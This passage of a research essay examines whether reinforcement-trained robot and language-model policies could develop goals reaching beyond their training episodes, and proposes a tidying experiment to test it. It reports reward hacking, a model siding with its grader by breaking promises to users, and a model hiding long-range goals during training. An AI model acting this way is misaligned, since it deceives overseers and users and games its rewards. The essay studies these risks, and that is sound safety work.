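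The policy might learn only to please the rater. If the method works, the policy gains a goal that extends beyond the episode, as intended, but Carlsmith worries that this goal may be slightly wrong. A rater who predicts results is worse at telling long-term goals apart than one who sees the results. The kitchen rater might give the same score to a robot that keeps the pans within everyone's reach and one that keeps them within only its own.

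Robot developers already reward robots for results that are useful later, but only on a small scale. RECAP's rule about where to stack a T-shirt helps with the next shirt, and the readiness tests in PARTS help with the next step. Carlsmith also suggests that developers may get long-term work from agents assembled from trained components, without training the whole agent on long-term results. HomeBody and MobiAgent work this way.

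### Goal misgeneralization

A correct reward can produce the wrong goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a well-known example from Langosco and colleagues (2022). A game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its developers rewarded.

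The agent pursued the wrong thing in the level, but running to the right is no more far-sighted than collecting a coin. The case supports Carlsmith's claim that equal rewards can hide different goals, but it doesn't show that the hidden goal tends to be the longer-range one.

### From nearby goals to distant ones

A policy can also learn from short tasks how to carry out much longer ones. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) study policies that receive a goal as input, such as a place to reach. They ask when a policy trained only on nearby goals will also reach distant ones.

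Their answer depends on a property they call planning invariance. A policy has it if it takes the same action whether its instruction is the final destination or a waypoint along the route. They obtain it by having the policy choose actions that reduce an estimated distance $d$, which must satisfy the triangle inequality

$$d(s,g)\le d(s,w)+d(w,g).$$

Here $s$ is the starting state, $g$ the goal and $w$ any waypoint. The distance from $g$ back to $s$ can be different, since going downstairs may be easier than going up.

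Suppose the policy acts optimally for every goal within 10 meters. A goal up to 20 meters away has a waypoint within 10 meters of both the start and the goal. The policy heads for the goal as it would head for the waypoint, for which it already acts optimally, so it also acts optimally for goals within 20 meters. The same argument extends the range to 40 meters, then 80, and so on. The proof requires the policy to succeed at all nearby goals from every starting point. A charger robot that only practices beside one socket doesn't meet this condition.

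Real policies lose some ability each time the distance doubles. In a simple navigation task, the best method kept about 80% of its success rate with each doubling, while some others kept about half. At those rates, if they all started from perfect success, the best method would succeed about 51% of the time after three doublings and the others about 12%. Myers and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 meters away and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods generalized much better than others, but none generalized perfectly. They also tested a simulated humanoid at distances of up to 50 meters, but left robotic manipulation to future work.

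These results weaken the assumption that a policy trained on short tasks can only do short tasks. But the four-legged robot was given each distant goal, and it had no reason to keep going once it got there. The experiments show how far a policy can pursue a goal it is given, not whether it would adopt a long-range goal of its own.

### World models and myopic agents

A policy that pursues long-range goals also needs some knowledge of what its actions lead to. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that certain agents must have this knowledge. They define a world model as the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

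They consider an agent that can carry out goals with up to $n$ subgoals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The researchers then offer it goals that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. Which way it chooses indicates which is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices yield an estimate $\hat P$ of each probability. The error is at most

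$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose an action has a 50% chance of working and an agent does at least 90% as well as possible. If the agent can handle goals with 11 subgoals, that chance can be estimated from its choices to within 24 percentage points. With 101 subgoals, the estimate is accurate to within 7.5 points. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, the world models recovered from the agents' choices became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

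A second theorem covers myopic agents, whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Even a perfect myopic agent's choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it can pick the best action without having learned how likely that action is to work.

This doesn't support using short episodes to limit agency, because "myopic" here means looking only one step ahead. At 50 commands a second, a 20-second plug insertion has 1,000 steps, so the charger policy isn't myopic in this sense. The first theorem doesn't apply to the charger policy either, because that theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals on request. A household planner comes closer to being such an agent. Whether an agent must learn a world model depends on the number and variety of subgoals it can handle, not on how long they take.

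Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the complete state of its world, which no household robot does, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it. Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A world model also doesn't determine which goals the agent has. But the same model can be used for any well-defined objective, so a capable general policy that acquired a long-range goal would already have much of the knowledge needed to pursue it.

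### What robot policies do in unfamiliar situations

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning. They trained two versions of the same VLA to put objects on a plate in simulation. They trained one to imitate 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program and the other by trial and error, with a reward of 0.1 for holding the right object and 1 for placing it. The table gives each version's success rates and, in parentheses, each rate as a share of that version's success rate in the training setting.

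| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training setting | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| New table | 71.9% (92%) | 84.4% (90%) |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2% (86%) | 89.1% (95%) |
| New object | 45.3% (58%) | 71.4% (76%) |
| Arm starts in an unfamiliar pose | 33.9% (43%) | 79.7% (85%) |
| Object moves during the attempt | 28.6% (37%) | 74.5% (79%) |

Reinforcement learning helped most when the robot had to adapt its movements. When an object moved, the imitation policy often continued its original motion, while the policy trained with reinforcement learning moved toward the object's new position. Liu and colleagues attribute this to practice, which took the arm into many more positions than the demonstrations had. Outcome-based training made the policy more goal-directed in new situations, but every test ended when the object reached the plate, so the tests don't show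 whether the policy learned longer-range goals.

Other tests raise doubts about how well robot policies represent goals. Many VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated manipulation tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the tasks. A policy told to pick up the salad dressing grasped a can of alphabet soup that stood in its place. When they removed the object, the gripper closed on air, and when they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movements.

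In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that one VLA did almost as well with a blank instruction as with the real one on a set of tasks involving different objects. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene as the target, success fell almost to zero. How well a VLA does without a useful instruction depends on how much it can infer about the task from the scene. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 47% of the time when every instruction was a generic command such as "do something", but only 11% of the time on the set where ten tasks share one scene.

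Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) give a more precise account in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. They corrected how LIBERO-PRO delivers instructions to the policies, then labeled 381 attempts by $\pi_{0.5}$ at altered tasks. The robot performed the original task in 52% of attempts and another task it had been trained on in 15%. It followed the new instruction at least approximately in 27%. So the policy uses language, but mainly to select a familiar movement, which it then adjusts by sight. When the researchers replaced part of the policy's internal state with the state for another task, the arm ended up nearer that task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 without the change.

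A policy like this is unlikely to have the goal "coins over all time", because pursuing coins in new circumstances requires representing coins, not just the movement that usually went with the word. This is somewhat reassuring about current motor policies, but developers are trying to fix the weakness behind it. Chen and colleagues trained a real robot arm on 400 demonstrations. When all of them used one layout, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with objects in new positions. When the demonstrations covered four layouts and training paired examples that required different movements, it succeeded in 35 of 40.

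Language understanding may improve in the same way. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit that found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA training data were linguistically unique, so training has done little to make policies sensitive to the exact wording.

### What reinforcement learning can strengthen

Even with better representations, reinforcement learning can only work with what a policy already does or could easily come to do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model, describes this with an equation from population genetics. If a behavior appears in a fraction $p$ of attempts, its log-odds $L$ change at approximately the rate

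$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2k\,g\,p(1-p),$$

where $k$ is a constant of the training method and $g$ is the behavior's advantage in reward over the alternatives. With the same advantage, a behavior that appears in half of attempts gains log-odds about 250 times as fast as one that appears in one attempt in a thousand.

In Carlsmith's example, the equation gives the goal "coins over all time" an advantage of about zero when the episode contains no chest, so training would neither strengthen nor weaken it. If the policy wasted time preparing for later episodes, the advantage would be negative and that behavior would fade.

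A trait can also spread because it happens to accompany something useful. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy model of this effect in which the reward depends only on the quality of an action. Traits that tended to accompany high-quality actions became more common, although the reward ignored them. A robot that handles objects carefully might also leave a tidier table, and rewarding the careful handling could make both habits more common. But in the toy model, a trait couldn't spread if none of the available actions displayed it.

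Several features of robot training limit the behavior a robot can learn. The charger robot's training leaves the VLA frozen and changes only two small networks, and one of PARTS's corrections can change only how far the gripper opens. A network this limited could hardly learn a long-range plan, whatever the reward. Training on a single task also provides little variation from which to learn a general goal. RECAP retrains the VLA itself, so it has fewer of these protections.

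Freezing a VLA, however, doesn't remove what it has learned. If it was built on a model trained on text about owners, replacement and off switches, it could already contain the concepts needed for a long-range goal. How much those concepts affect the arm's movements depends partly on the design. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares two policies built on frozen vision-language models and finds that one scores 18.3 percentage points higher on the LIBERO-Plus tests. It attributes the difference to how information from the frozen model reaches the movements.

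Training on many tasks weakens the other protection, because a behavior learned in one task can appear in another. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports experiments in which a model usually did well by using a key but sometimes should have switched to a hammer. When the model had seen very few switches before reinforcement learning, training reduced its already small probability of using the hammer by between a quarter and a half. Yet in one run, the probability of switching under a particular rule rose by 93 percentage points even though the model had never tried the hammer under that rule during training, evidently because success under the other rules carried over. A robot trained on 50 household tasks could likewise learn to prepare for later steps in tasks where preparation helps, and then do it in tasks where it doesn't.

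### Reward-seeking in language models

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can instill a more general aim comes from language models. Højmark and colleagues study reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents whatever grades it and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because seeking a good grade and trying to do the task well usually lead to the same behavior.

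To test whether a model cares what its grader wants, the researchers trained two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. They then put both copies in a situation where finishing the task meant breaking an explicit promise. If the model cares what its grader wants, the two copies should behave differently.

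The study applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader against users and developers. Their sensitivity to users' and developers' preferences changed comparatively little, so the trend isn't just a growing tendency to believe documents.

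The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce it with the open model Olmo 3. Olmo's reinforcement learning may have differed from o3's in amount or variety, among other things.

A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that variety in training tasks matters. With enough variety, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in every task, even when each task needs its own trick. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test arguments like this one on real models.

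None of this is yet evidence of beyond-episode goals. A model that seeks high grades for their own sake may lose interest once it has them. A model could also seek them to protect some later aim, but Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both cases.

No one has tested whether reinforcement learning has a similar effect on robots, and the method would be hard to adapt. It relies on changing a model's beliefs with documents, and it isn't clear that documents about graders would affect the movements of a policy that often fails to act on a changed instruction. The charger robot also practices only one task, for at most 1,000 episodes, so its training does little to favor a strategy that works everywhere.

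*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A simulated boat that spins in circles to collect points is reward hacking without any concept of what rewards it. The policy that opened the wrong drawer could be doing the same. A motor policy would need some representation of the grader before it could seek reward in Højmark and colleagues' sense. A VLA might inherit that representation from its language model, and training on hundreds of tasks with the same reward model could make the representation useful. The transfer is more direct for a planner, which is a language model and may have learned to seek reward before anyone connected it to a robot.

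### An experiment on present costs and later gains

An experiment could test whether a robot policy has goals that extend beyond the episode by letting it accept a small loss now for a larger gain after the episode ends. Krueger and colleagues ran a similar test using their version of the prisoner's dilemma, but they used simple learners and didn't vary episode length or the number of tasks.

The robots would train in simulation, where exact resets are easy. Each policy would start from the same VLA and differ in three respects:

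- **Episode length:** 20-second attempts at single steps, or ten-minute jobs made of the same steps.
- **Resets:** the simulator restores the scene after each episode, or leaves it as it is.
- **Task variety:** one kind of job, or 50.

This makes eight combinations. In all of them, the software would stop adding up rewards at the end of the episode, and nobody would select policies by their results over several episodes. Otherwise, a preference for later gains might just reflect training on rewards from beyond the episode. Long episodes produce fewer outcome judgments per hour, so training should continue until all the policies are about equally good at the current task, not for a fixed time.

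Then the researchers would stop all learning and give each policy a workbench with scattered tools. Putting the tools in order takes 5 seconds. The test has three versions:

| Version | Effect of tidying | Who should tidy |
|---|---|---|
| Present job | Saves 8 seconds before the verdict | Any policy that understands the benefit |
| Next job | Saves 8 seconds after the verdict | Only a policy that cares about later jobs |
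| No next job | Saves nothing | Only a policy that tidies out of habit |

The third version is needed because a robot that always tidies may not be planning ahead. A policy with a goal that extends beyond the episode should tidy when there is a next job but not when there is none. It should also tidy more often as the time saved later grows from, say, 2 seconds to 20. These times would have to be shorter for policies trained on 20-second attempts, so that the first version fits within an episode.

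The policy must be able to tell whether another job is coming. Since VLAs often mishandle new instructions, a visible cue, such as a stack of unbuilt shelves beside the bench, would be safer than a sentence. The policies would need to learn what the cue means during training, from cases where the next shelf belongs to the same episode. For the short-episode policies, each shelf could be a miniature one that takes a few seconds. If a policy ignores the cue even when the benefit of tidying comes before the episode is scored, it hasn't learned what the cue means, and its failure to tidy for the next job wouldn't be evidence about its goals.

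Detecting a rise in tidying from 10% to 20% would take about 200 trials of each version. It would also take several separately trained policies for each combination, because results can vary between training runs. For example, only some of Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning runs kept cooperating.

If longer episodes increased tidying for the next job even with resets and a single task, that would be the first evidence from robots for Carlsmith's intuition about long episodes. If tidying increased only with many tasks, that would suggest that policies learn a general habit of preparing and apply it even to jobs that come after the attempt is scored. If the increase depended on leaving out resets, the researchers should first check whether the software was mistakenly crediting actions in one episode for rewards in a later one. They could test Carlsmith's other case by adding a ninth group,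 trained on 20-second attempts that raters score by how well the scene is set up for later jobs.

Carlsmith suggests that developers could make the same kind of offer in training, letting a model trade coins now for more coins later, and train it not to accept. He adds that this is reliable only before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model that wants coins over all time might refuse the trade to hide its goal. A motor policy that has trouble telling soup from salad dressing is unlikely to do this. A general-purpose planner might, so its refusal would be weaker evidence that it lacks long-range goals.
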